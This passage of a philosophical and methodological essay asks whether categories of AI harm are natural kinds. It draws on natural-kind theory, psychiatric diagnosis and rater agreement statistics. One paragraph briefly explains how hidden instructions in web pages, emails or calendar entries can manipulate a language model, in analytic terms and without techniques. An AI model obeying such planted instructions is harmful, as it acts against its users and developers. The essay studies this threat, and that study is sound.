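In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived a much stricter standard. They held that a word like "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people call gold, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Kripke argued that a shiny yellow metal without the atomic number 79 would not be gold, even if a jeweller couldn't tell the difference. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that resembles water in every way except its chemical composition, and concluded that the liquid isn't water. For essentialists, a natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties shared by all its members and nothing else. Some also require sharp boundaries between kinds, like the one between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18.

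No category of AI harm has an essence of this sort, at least if the essence must lie inside the output or the model. If an assistant correctly names a country's president, who then resigns overnight, the same answer is a factual error the next morning, although the model has not changed. A harmless word in one language can be a slur in another. The login script is exploitable only because of how the shop's database handles what the script sends it.

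This is less damaging than it sounds, because biological species have the same problem. Matthew Slater's *Less Work for Theories Natural Kinds* describes how philosophers of biology turned against essentialism when they saw how poorly it fitted species. T. E. Wilkerson, who remained an essentialist, had to conclude that most species are not natural kinds and that some natural kinds may have only one member. Since the essentialist standard excludes even species such as tigers, we learn little about slurs from finding that it excludes them too.

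### Clusters of properties

Richard Boyd proposed a looser standard with species in mind. On his account, many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters. The members of such a kind share a family of properties that tend to occur together, though any one member may lack some of them. The properties occur together because having some of them makes the others more likely or because an underlying mechanism produces them. "Homeostatic" means that departures from the cluster tend not to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of human height. A few people grow extremely tall, but the disorders responsible often shorten their lives, so they have fewer children and such heights stay rare.

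The mechanism condition rules out coincidences. Suppose the three assistants that used the most slurs last month also wrote the most exploitable code. Without a reason for the pattern, we would have no grounds to expect a fourth assistant to follow it. The reason might be that all three developers skimped on the same stage of training, or that one general tendency in a model affects everything it writes. Either explanation would be a reason to treat the umbrella category as a real kind.

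Training is a good candidate for a homeostatic mechanism, because a developer who penalises every output on a list pushes the model back towards the same pattern whenever its outputs deviate. The resulting cluster would exist because of the list, but that doesn't disqualify it as a real category, since vitamin C made in a factory is still vitamin C. Ian Hacking thought that kinds of people differ radically from natural kinds because people change in response to being classified, which he called a looping effect. Cooper (2004) argues in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds* that his reasoning fails.

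Boyd's account has been influential in psychiatry. In a 2011 paper, Kenneth Kendler, Peter Zachar and Carl Craver argued that psychiatric disorders are better understood as "mechanistic property clusters" than as kinds with essences, social constructions or practical conveniences. On their view, causes at several levels, from genes to social surroundings, interact to produce and sustain a disorder. Symptoms can also sustain each other. In depression, for example, poor sleep can worsen a low mood, which makes it harder to sleep. A disorder can then be real even though its patients vary and its borders are vague.

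The AI equivalent would be failures that cause one another. This can happen within one conversation, when a model states a falsehood and then supports it with others. It is harder to see how a slur in a reply to a customer could cause a flawed script in someone else's session. If those two failures belong in the same category, it is probably because they share an earlier cause.

However, the number of mechanisms can depend on how people count them. Craver has pointed out that people decide partly by convention whether two mechanisms are of the same kind and where one ends and another begins. If a model's whole training counts as one mechanism, all its failures have a common cause, but tracing each habit to the training examples that taught it may reveal three separate causes for the wrong dose, the slur and the script.

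Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, drops the mechanism condition and requires only that the cluster be stable. He argues that a mechanism doesn't guarantee stability. The thermostat in his guest room is a homeostatic mechanism, but it won't keep the temperature steady if its wiring is unreliable. A robot built to switch it back on would also need something to keep it working. He argues that stability doesn't require a mechanism either. As far as anyone knows, nothing holds the charge, spin and mass of an up quark together, yet they always occur together. And two species of fruit fly that don't interbreed can stay alike just because they inherited the same traits and nothing has disturbed them.

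By this standard, the umbrella could qualify on correlation alone, if models that did badly on one failure also did badly on the others and the pattern held in newer models. How long the pattern has to last depends on the purpose. Slater allows that a species in the process of splitting can still serve as a kind in medicine, where it doesn't have to stay stable for a million years. Likewise, a correlation that lasts a year could help a hospital choose an assistant but would be a poor basis for a law. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, objects that stability leaves out causal explanation, which scientists need some kinds for. An engineer who knows only that slurs and exploitable code go together cannot tell whether fixing the code will affect the slurs.

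Khalidi still explains natural kinds by their causes but drops the requirement of homeostasis. For him, a natural kind is a highly connected node in a causal network, where a few core properties cause many others, which may cause still more. In gold, the core properties are the atomic number and one of a few mass numbers, and the colour, density and melting point follow when enough atoms come together. He contrasts this with identical plastic widgets that a factory makes on a billionaire's whim. Each weighs a kilogram and is ten centimetres long, but only because the blueprint requires it, and the combination of these properties has no further effects. A company's list of forbidden outputs could be like the blueprint, if the outputs on it had nothing in common except that the company forbids them.

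Insecurity, in the sense that attackers can manipulate the system, seems to fit Khalidi's account best of the categories under the umbrella. A language model takes in its developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of words, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions it should follow from material it should only read. This core property would explain why attackers can hide instructions in a web page, an email or a calendar entry, and somebody who had seen only the web page attack could have predicted the others. Exploitable code fits less clearly. An unchecked database query and a password left in a script are different flaws, but a model may have learned both from the same carelessly written public code.

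Factual error is a weaker category, partly because its definition leaves the cause open. A model may state a falsehood because its training data contained a mistake, the world has since changed, it filled a gap with a guess, or it hedged badly between two sources. Guesses seem more like a real category than factual errors as a whole. They are probably more common on obscure subjects and should change when someone repeats the question, while an error copied from the training data should come back the same. Offensiveness is also a mixture. A politely worded stereotype and an obscene joke about nobody in particular have no vocabulary or target in common, so a filter that catches the joke could easily miss the stereotype.

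### Jade and weeds

A category can also look uniform when it is not. Jewellers use the name "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) supposes that people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. Their records would still be strong evidence that jadeite is green, but they would no longer support the claim that jade is green, because they include no nephrite.

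To show what goes wrong, Kim lets F, G and H stand for any properties. Observing Fs that are G confirms that all Fs are G. Each of these Fs is also an example of a wider rule, that everything that is F or H is G. If these examples confirm the wider rule, they also confirm what it implies, that all Hs are G. We could then learn about Hs by looking only at Fs, which is absurd.

A company could make this mistake without noticing. Suppose it tests a filter on ten thousand slurs, finds that the filter catches nearly all of them, and reports that the filter catches safety failures, since slurs are safety failures. Exploitable scripts are safety failures too, so a customer concludes that the filter also catches those, although nobody has tested it on them.

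Defining a category with an "or" is a problem only when the things it joins are unlike in the ways that matter. Any category can be split in two, since every emerald is either African or non-African. But Kim argues that African emeralds resemble other emeralds in the ways that matter, while jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, don't resemble each other in those ways. We therefore need experiments to find out whether slurs and exploitable scripts are unlike in the relevant ways.

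Kim was mainly concerned with pain. He argued that if different physical states produce pain in humans, reptiles and Martians, then pain is no more a scientific kind than jade is. *Emergence Unscathed*, a reply to Kim, rejects this conclusion. The reply has some merit, because things with different internal structures can behave alike if they do the same job. For example, much of what economists learn about coins also applies to bank balances. A heading that covers different mechanisms can still be useful, but somebody has to check whether a finding about one mechanism applies to the others.

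The philosopher Rachel Cooper uses weeds to explain her view of mental illness in a response to *Classifying Madness*, the psychiatrist Double's 2006 review of her book of the same name. A weed is an unwanted plant, so calling a daisy a weed is partly a value judgement. But daisies, buttercups and stinging nettles are natural kinds whatever gardeners think of them. In the same way, Cooper says, calling schizophrenia a disease is partly a value judgement, yet types of schizophrenia may well be natural kinds. Double is sceptical because he thinks that if the DSM could divide mental illness into natural categories, psychiatrists would surely have found some by now.

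The umbrella category is more like "weed" than like "jade". Jade is two minerals that were mistaken for one, whereas a wrong dose and a slur are easy to tell apart. They appear on the same list because the same companies want to prevent both. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini define AI safety by its aim of preventing or reducing harm. Such a category can be useful. A gardener with a list of weeds knows what to look for, and a hoe works on most of them. But a weedkiller for broad-leaved plants doesn't kill couch grass, and a remedy for one AI harm may likewise not work on another.

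Factual error is more like jade, a single name for two different minerals. False statements look alike, since most are fluent sentences that happen to be untrue, but they can have different causes. A developer could greatly reduce the errors that come from guessing and announce that its model makes fewer factual errors, while the model still gives a wrong drug dose that it copied from its training data.

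A category defined by people's wishes can still pick out a loose property cluster. Weeds are plants that people don't want, but many of them grow fast, produce a lot of seed and do well in disturbed soil, because those traits make a plant hard to get rid of. The same could be true of "safety" if the outputs that people most want to stop tend to come from the same weakness in a model, so the comparison with weeds doesn't quite rule out "safety" as a real category.

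### Can a harm be a natural kind?

A sceptic might say that no evidence of this sort could help, because no category of harms can be a natural kind. Whether an output is harmful depends on what people value, while natural kinds do not.

Cooper's example of weeds shows what is wrong with this argument. It may succeed against the umbrella category, which groups outputs because they are harmful, but it doesn't apply to a specific type of failure that people happen to find harmful. Whether a stated dose is wrong doesn't depend on whether anybody minds, and a tester can demonstrate that a script lets people in without a password. Offensiveness is more vulnerable to the argument, because calling a remark demeaning is already an evaluation. But researchers can still study facts about offensiveness, such as which words most speakers of a language take as insults.

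A term can express disapproval and still name something real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Hacking, who compared child abuse with satanic ritual abuse. Both terms condemn what they describe. Paediatricians in Denver introduced the idea of child abuse in 1961, and investigators went on to find abused children. But when an inquiry in Britain in the 1990s examined reports of satanic ritual abuse, it found no evidence for any of the charges.

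In 1992 Jerome Wakefield proposed a well-known way to separate facts from values in psychiatry, defining a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction". A dysfunction occurs when some mechanism in a person fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and it is harmful if it does harm by the standards of the person's culture. Grief after a death is painful, but it isn't normally a disorder, because no mechanism has failed. A dysfunction that does no harm isn't a disorder either. If Wakefield is right, dysfunctions could form a natural class even though disorders do not.

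Wakefield's critics doubt that the dysfunction part of his definition is free of values, or that it covers the right cases. Bill Fulford argues that judging something to be failing to function already involves values. Scott Lilienfeld and Lori Marino objected that natural selection did not directly shape every mental function. Reading, for instance, is too recent for selection to have shaped it directly, yet people can have a reading disorder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)*, Dominic Murphy sees no guarantee that common-sense ideas of disorder match the hidden causal structure that scientists seek. In *The Concept of Disorder Revisited*, Cooper thinks that the concept is changing but expects one claim about it to last, which is that biological facts alone cannot define disorder. Wakefield could accept that claim, since it is why he included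 harm in his definition.

AI models have designers, so applying Wakefield's formula to them doesn't require guessing at an evolutionary history. The International AI Safety Report defines "malfunction" as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which comes close to Wakefield's dysfunction. The wrong dose and the login script both qualify, as does an unprompted slur from an assistant that its developer meant to be polite. But this definition makes dysfunction depend on what people want, and Wakefield wanted dysfunction to be the factual part of his formula.

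One could instead define a model's function as what it was trained to do. A model trained only to continue text may then be working properly when it follows a page of abuse with a slur. The slur would be a harm without a dysfunction, like grief, and so would a fraudulent email that an obedient assistant writes for a criminal. The wrong dose might or might not be a dysfunction, depending on whether the training rewarded true statements or merely plausible ones.

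### Many real divisions

John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" holds that the world is complicated enough for many classifications to be real at once, even when they cut across each other. Florists sell the calla lily as a lily, while botanists place it outside the genus *Lilium*, and Dupré would say that both groupings are legitimate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses psychiatric categories to make the case for this view.

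Promiscuous realism would explain how a list of outputs and a list of causes can both be sound even though they sort slurs differently. It also makes calling a category "real" a much weaker claim. The umbrella category might well track a genuine similarity, such as one company's responsibility for all three outputs, but this would not help anyone predict the next failure.

Brigandt therefore argues that philosophers should study a kind together with the aims that lead people to use it, including practical, ethical and political ones, and that its best boundary is the one that serves those aims. For example, the wish to conserve the Alabama sturgeon played a part in the debate over whether it was a separate species or a population within a larger one. After scientists recognised it as a species, it gained legal status as a critically endangered one. Aims can also conflict. Dividing species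 more finely may protect more populations, but it can also produce more small, vulnerable species than anybody can conserve. Khalidi takes the opposite view and warns that practical interests can distract investigators from real causal patterns.

The umbrella category may serve a company that wants one team to check every harmful output before a release, but it probably gets in the way of a researcher who wants to know why a model writes exploitable code. Brigandt's approach allows both people their categories, but a category's success in the company's work is no evidence that it suits the researcher's. In *Mental Disorder as a Practical Psychiatric Kind*, O'Connor goes further than Brigandt about mental disorders, treating them as products of psychiatric practice whose structure is normative, not natural.

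Ludwig (2023), in *From naturalness to materiality*, would replace "natural kind" with "material kind". He holds that the material world limits how people can classify things without leaving only one option, and that these limits come in degrees, have several dimensions and depend on the purpose of the classification. If a category is a stable cluster but useful for only one narrow purpose, Ludwig would describe it that way and see no point in arguing over whether it is really natural. That is sensible advice for AI harms, since "factual error" could pass one standard and fail another, and an engineer would need to know which standards it passes.

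### Dropping the word

If a term groups unlike things, people could stop using it. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that scientists should do this with "emotion". Sudden fear at a loud noise is a quick, automatic reaction that humans share with other animals, while guilt can last for years and involves much thought. Griffiths compared "emotion" to the ancient astronomers' category of everything beyond the Moon's orbit, which has a clear boundary but contains things with nothing special in common.

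Edouard Machery made a similar case against "concept" in 2009. Psychologists had argued for decades over whether a person's concept of a dog consists of typical features, memories of particular dogs, or a small theory of why dogs are the way they are. Machery thinks that people have all three, that these have little in common, and that using one word for all of them encouraged a pointless dispute over which was correct. An eliminativist about "safety" would say the same of disputes over what makes a model safe. Developers would report how often a model states falsehoods, insults people, writes exploitable code or obeys hidden instructions, without combining the results into a single score.

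Slater discusses Matthew Barker's reply to such proposals, which presents the eliminativist with a dilemma. If the narrower categories share something of general interest, that is a reason to keep the broad term. If they don't, it is unclear why each narrower category should be kept, because the same doubts apply to it. The reply has some force here, since anyone who drops "safety" for being a mixture should apparently drop "factual error" as well, and could go on splitting until only single outputs remained. But an eliminativist can stop splitting at any category that supports inferences, as vulnerability to hidden instructions seems to.

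Another reply is that a broad term may name a role that different things can play. Daniel Weiskopf defends "concept" in roughly this way, arguing that different mental structures can play the same part in thinking. Slater, who wants to keep theories of natural kinds but narrow their scope, points out that many good categories were never meant to be projectible. One of his laboratory examples is samples that must be stored in a freezer at −70 degrees. That category isn't arbitrary, and no laboratory would give it up, but it would be strange to look for a nature that the samples share.

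"Safety" could survive as a practical category of this sort. The danger is that people will treat it, unlike a freezer label, as a theory of what its members have in common. For example, a buyer may well read a "safety score" as a measurement of one thing.

Dropping a shared word also has a downside. Ludwig describes a defence of the term "natural kind" by Stijn Conix and Pei-Shan Chi, who found that researchers writing about it cite each other's work across disciplines, and took this as a sign that the term usefully connects them. Ludwig replies that heavy cross-citation could equally be a symptom of a self-perpetuating debate, though he now grants that critics should offer a better term and not just remove the old one. "Safety" brings together people who study insults and people who study software flaws, and one could study whether they learn anything from each other.

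### Five tests

The theories differ on what a kind is, but they suggest empirical tests for the umbrella category and each category under it.

- Agreement: is the category reliable? Gardeners may agree perfectly about weeds, but without agreement, researchers who run the other tests may be measuring different things under one name.
- Co-variation: do models that fail more often in one way also fail more often in another, even among models of similar general ability? Slater's account needs this pattern to hold in new models as well.
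- Common cause: if an engineer changes one thing in a model, do the failures change together? Boyd's mechanisms and Khalidi's core properties both predict that they should.
- Common remedy: does a fix for one failure reduce another that nobody aimed it at? Very blunt remedies don't count. An assistant that declines every request will never misstate a dose, use a slur or write an exploitable script.
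- Fitness for a stated purpose: does the category do a particular job, such as assigning responsibility or warning a buyer, better than a narrower category would? Somebody has to name the job first, because almost any category is good for something.

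## Do people agree on which category a case belongs to?

A team's members have to agree on which outputs are slurs before they can find out whether slurs and exploitable code go together. Psychiatrists have measured this kind of agreement in their diagnoses since the 1950s, and it has often been disappointingly low. People who build AI harm taxonomies have only begun to measure it, and their few figures are easy to misread.

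### Why 92% can be a poor score

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each read the same 100 replies from an AI assistant and mark the offensive ones.

| | Ben: offensive | Ben: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: offensive | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ana: not offensive | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 replies out of 100. But most of the replies are harmless, so two people who each marked six replies at random would also agree on most of them. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

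κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. By chance, Ana and Ben would both mark a reply 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the time, and both pass it 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the time. Adding these gives a p_e of 0.8872, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the two sets of labels are unrelated, and negative when people agree less often than chance predicts (University of York, *Measurement in Health and Disease*).

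If Ben had marked no replies as offensive, which he could have done without reading them, he and Ana would have agreed on 94, more than before, but their kappa would have been 0. If half the replies had been offensive and Ana and Ben had still disagreed on eight, each marking four that the other didn't, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

Kappa tends to fall when a category is rare, even if the reviewers are just as accurate. If two reviewers each catch 90% of offensive replies and wrongly mark 5% of the others as offensive, and their mistakes are independent, their kappa is about 0.72 when half the replies are offensive but about 0.41 when one in twenty is. So if an assistant rarely uses slurs, a low kappa for that category may be partly due to their rarity.

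### Schizophrenia in New York and London

Around 1970, hospitals in New York diagnosed much more schizophrenia than hospitals in London, and less manic-depressive illness. The US–UK Diagnostic Project investigated why by interviewing patients, rating videotapes and reviewing case records. According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016), the project found that the doctors were using inconsistent methods. London doctors would have diagnosed manic-depressive illness in many of the patients whom New York doctors called schizophrenic.

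Psychiatrists within each city could have agreed with one another perfectly, and nobody would have noticed the problem without comparing the cities. An AI company runs the same risk if it measures agreement only among its own reviewers, who have all had the same training.

In 1974 Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss re-analysed earlier studies of psychiatric diagnosis. They considered a kappa satisfactory only if it was above 0.7, and concluded that the reliability of diagnosis "is not good". The first two editions of the DSM had defined many disorders by their supposed psychological causes. DSM-III instead used explicit criteria that mostly left causes out. Spitzer drew on criteria that a group at Washington University in St. Louis had developed for research, which included a heading for "undiagnosed psychiatric illness". Surís and colleagues report that members of the group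 found this heading applied to as many as a third of their patients. Strict criteria may therefore improve agreement on the named disorders partly by leaving many difficult cases undiagnosed.

The kappas did rise in the DSM-III field trials, as this table shows. Its figures come from *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026).

| Diagnosis | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
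|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mood disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 (bipolar I), 0.28 (major depression) |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalised anxiety) |

The last column is not quite comparable with the others because the DSM-III trials put depression and mania in one broad group. Agreement is usually higher for broad groups than for the diagnoses within them. Similarly, two people reviewing an AI's reply may agree that it is offensive but disagree about whether it is hate or harassment. So higher agreement on "unsafe" than on the categories under it doesn't mean that "unsafe" is the more natural category.

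### The DSM-5 trials

In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, Regier, Narrow, Clarke and colleagues (2013) tested draft diagnoses at eleven academic centres. They first grouped patients by existing diagnosis or symptoms, so that rarer disorders would be well represented. They then assigned each patient at random to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient separately in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. Each clinician then filled in a computerised checklist of symptoms.

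The kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) was 0.67. For major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, it was 0.28, and for generalised anxiety disorder it was 0.20. For mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis, it was almost exactly zero in adults. Agreement on the same definition could also vary widely between sites. The kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

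The result for depression was awkward because its criteria had not changed since the previous edition. Regier and colleagues suggest that patients who met the criteria for several disorders at once were part of the problem. If one clinician records every disorder and another records only PTSD because it seems to explain all the symptoms, they agree on PTSD and disagree on the rest. AI reviewers could easily disagree in the same way about a wrong drug dose, if one ticks both "health advice" and "misinformation" and the other only "health advice".

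### How much agreement is enough?

Before the results came out, Helena Kraemer and other members of the DSM-5 team argued that psychiatrists expected too much. They wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous", 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They pointed to results from other branches of medicine, such as the kappas of 0.36 to 0.60 found when doctors judged anaemia by looking at the lining of the eyelid.

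Spitzer, Jean Endicott and Williams (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that the comparison was misleading. One of the medical studies, on skin infections in children, had found kappas of about 0.4, which the researchers themselves called "poor". The DSM-III trials had reached an overall kappa of 0.66 for major disorders when two clinicians saw each patient separately, so Spitzer and his colleagues thought kappas below 0.6 were concerning. A commentary in Psychiatric Times complained that accepting kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 would take psychiatry back more than thirty years.

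In a reply to Spitzer, Endicott and Williams, the DSM-5 team questioned the figures from the DSM-III trials. Clinicians in those trials had chosen which patients to include, and nobody had checked that the two assessments were independent. Both tend to inflate kappa. Only three diagnoses seemed to have had 25 or more cases, and four reported kappas of 1.00 were each based on three cases or fewer.

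The verdict depends heavily on the threshold. The DSM-5 trials produced precise enough kappas for 23 diagnoses, counting adults and children separately. Regier and colleagues rated 14 of them "good" or "very good", and the head of the DSM-5 task force described the "good to very good reliability of most diagnoses" in Psychiatric News (2012). Only major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia), with a kappa of 0.78, would have passed the threshold that Spitzer and Fleiss used in 1974.

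The DSM-III figures were probably too high, but unreliable examinations elsewhere in medicine don't justify accepting unreliable diagnoses. How much agreement is enough depends on what people use the labels for. A company that only tracks whether its assistant insults people more often than it did last month can tolerate noisy labels if it has many of them. But a kappa of 0.3 is far too low if the company suspends a customer's account because of a single label.

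### Two doctors in one room

The ICD-11 field studies involved about 19,000 health professionals from 165 countries, according to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*. In the reliability studies, two clinicians attended the same interview and made their diagnoses. Agreement was much higher than in the DSM-5 trials. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* gives a kappa of 0.87 for schizophrenia, compared with 0.46 for DSM-5. *The Italian ICD-11 field trial* found kappas of 0.85 for schizophrenia and 0.79 for schizoaffective disorder, which combines symptoms of psychosis and mood disorder.

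Different methods probably explain much of the gap. Patients may give different answers in separate interviews, whereas clinicians who share an interview hear the same answers. However, *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* also cites a meta-analysis in which neither the type of interview nor the choice of manual explained the variation between studies.

Two people who label the same AI transcript are like two clinicians observing the same interview. To copy the DSM-5 design, two testers would question the model separately and each say what was wrong with it. They would probably agree less, because they would ask different questions and get different answers. So high agreement on how to label transcripts does not guarantee high agreement on which category a model belongs to, such as "prone to slurs".

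Doctors often disagree even when they read the same case. Boberg and colleagues gave written case histories to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, who chose from a list of 30 diagnoses in ICD-10, the previous edition. Each doctor received two of nine cases. Agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for many raters and incomplete data. Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. Experienced doctors did not agree with each other significantly more than beginners did.

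The doctors agreed well on some cases, including one that 94% diagnosed as bipolar disorder. They split on another, which was written as a case of schizophrenia but also had prominent obsessive symptoms. For that case, 41% diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. This split looks more like two ways of reading the case than random error. Under ICD-10, schizophrenia takes precedence in such cases, but many doctors did not apply this rule, and they had not been told to use the criteria systematically. AI reviewers may need similar rules for outputs with more than one fault, and reminders to follow them.

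### Disagreement over AI incidents

The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, have met disagreement about what counts as one incident, which has to be settled before incidents can be categorised. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes this difficulty. For example, the Dutch tax authority's false accusations of fraud could be a single incident or a separate one for each family. Kappa can't measure this disagreement, because it compares the labels that raters give to a fixed list of cases.

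Annotators have applied the CSET taxonomy, which separates tangible from intangible harm, to 214 incidents in the database. To reduce variation between annotators, the taxonomy's designers repeatedly revised the definitions and examples, and added questions about the setting of each incident to direct attention to the essential details. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm was especially hard to record because it was often unclear whether the harm had occurred or merely could have. Paeth and colleagues give no measure of agreement, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

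The database's Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy lets annotators mark a technical cause as "known" or "potential". This seems sensible, because annotators can show when they are guessing and a later editor can revise the guess when more facts come out.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement figure for a taxonomy of AI security incidents, where security concerns whether attackers can manipulate or break into the AI system. Three of the authors tagged five incidents. Because they could choose their tags freely, the team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two people share by the number of different tags they used between them. If each person uses six tags and five match, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. The average over the five incidents was also 0.71, with a range of 0.65 to 0.78.

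Bieringer and colleagues call this good agreement, but the index doesn't correct for chance, so it is not comparable with a kappa of 0.71. The coders had also helped write the taxonomy, and they coded only five incidents. They disagreed most about the harm. Two of them knew much less about that subject than the third, which may fully explain the disagreement. Harm may also be harder to classify than an attack, which would fit the experience of the incident database's editors. When the team tried ChatGPT as a coder, its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55.

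### Falsehoods, insults and flawed code

Developers train and test safety filters on large sets of labelled conversations. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and chatbot answers with 14 harm categories, crowdworkers agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe. Slightly more than half the answers were unsafe, so chance agreement would be about 50%, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.63. But this figure only measures agreement on whether an answer was safe, not which harm category it belonged to. Two people can agree an answer is unsafe even if one objects to an insult in it and the other to a false claim.

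A single agreement figure can also hide differences between groups of raters. For *DICES* (2023), Google researchers had more than a hundred Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds judge each of 350 chatbot conversations, and kept every answer instead of only the majority's. Later analysis found that race and ethnicity, combined with gender, helped to predict who would call a conversation unsafe. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found a sharper divide over offensive posts. Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely than others to call anti-Black posts toxic, and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A company that hired all its raters from one group might never notice such differences.

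People seem to agree more about falsehoods than about insults. In *FEVER* (2018), annotators judged whether evidence from Wikipedia supported a factual claim, refuted it or was insufficient, with a kappa of 0.68. In *Ex Machina* (2017), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon asked people whether comments by Wikipedia editors were personal attacks, and alpha was 0.45. Neither set of texts came from an AI system, and the tasks had different options and different proportions of bad cases, so the size of the gap means little. The direction of the gap is unsurprising, since a fact-checker can look up the answer, while whether a remark is an attack depends partly on how the reader takes it.

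Exploitable code should be even easier to agree on, at least in simple cases, because a tester can type the attack into the login page and see whether it lets them in. Reviewers who only read the code may disagree more, especially when a flaw matters only in combination with another part of the website.

### Twenty out of twenty

People can agree that a statement is false and still disagree about which category it belongs to. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of AI systems into six classes by the part of the system that failed, such as infrastructure, evaluation, or safety and compliance. Bajaj labelled 50 incidents, 14 of them composites built from anonymised company failures. A second rater, an engineer at Meta, then labelled 20 of the incidents without seeing Bajaj's labels. The two raters agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00.

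The small sample limits this result but doesn't invalidate it. If the true rate of agreement were 86%, two raters would still match on all 20 cases about one time in twenty. With the chance agreement of 21% that Bajaj reports, an 86% rate would give a kappa of about 0.82, which is still high.

The choice of rater is a bigger problem. The engineer had written a paper that *Evaluation Blindness* cites and builds on, as Bajaj discloses. Someone already working on the same kind of failure is more likely to share Bajaj's assumptions than someone from another field. The incident descriptions may also have made some labels obvious. Both raters put a Waymo car's driving error under evaluation failures because the stated cause was a gap in the test data. A simple keyword search of the descriptions matched 49 of Bajaj's 50 labels, although Bajaj had developed the search patterns on those same incidents.

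Two of the incidents involved hallucinated legal advice or citations. Bajaj explains that the mechanism, a model making things up, pointed to "model drift", while the consequence, legal liability, pointed to "safety and compliance". Both raters chose the consequence. If both had chosen the mechanism, kappa would still have been 1.00, so a perfect score gives no reason to prefer one way of classifying the incidents to the other. "Model drift" was also a poor fit, because Bajaj defines it as a shift in a model's behaviour, and a model can invent a court case without having changed.

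### Agreement on arbitrary categories

People can agree perfectly on an arbitrary category, such as replies with an even number of words. Regier and colleagues make a similar point about medicine using a better category, fever. Two doctors with a thermometer can agree on who has a fever, but those patients may have many different diseases.

Trying to increase agreement can also change what a category covers. *Psychiatry's contribution to the public stereotype of schizophrenia* describes how this happened with schizophrenia. Eugen Bleuler, who introduced the term, emphasised subtle disturbances that a doctor could detect only by attending closely to how a patient spoke and thought. Kurt Schneider's list of "first rank symptoms" was much easier to apply, because a patient either reported them or did not. These symptoms became prominent in the DSM-III definition, where one of six symptoms was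 enough for the diagnosis and five of the six were hallucinations or delusions.

An AI company could raise its kappa for offensiveness in the same way, by defining an offensive reply as one that contains a word from a fixed list. Ana and Ben would then agree on every reply, but both would label a politely worded stereotype inoffensive.

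## Do the failures vary together?

To find out whether assistants that use more slurs also give more wrong drug doses, researchers have to score many assistants on several kinds of failure and look for patterns in the scores. Agreement between reviewers about what counts as a slur doesn't answer that question. The usual tool for finding such patterns is factor analysis, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904 to study intelligence. Psychiatrists have since used it to question many of the boundaries between their diagnoses.

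### From correlations to factors

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A correlation matrix lists the correlation for every pair of quantities in a set. This invented matrix covers four failure rates across many assistants.

| | Wrong doses | Wrong dates | Slurs | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
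| Wrong dates | 0.72 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Slurs | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Stereotypes | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a search for a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would produce such a table. Two are enough here, and an analyst might name them "inaccuracy" and "offensiveness". Each failure has a loading, which measures how closely it follows its factor. If doses load on inaccuracy at 0.9 and dates at 0.8, doses and dates should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, as they do. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on offensiveness give the 0.56 for slurs and stereotypes. The remaining numbers follow if the two factors correlate at 0.25. For example, doses and slurs should then correlate at 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.18.

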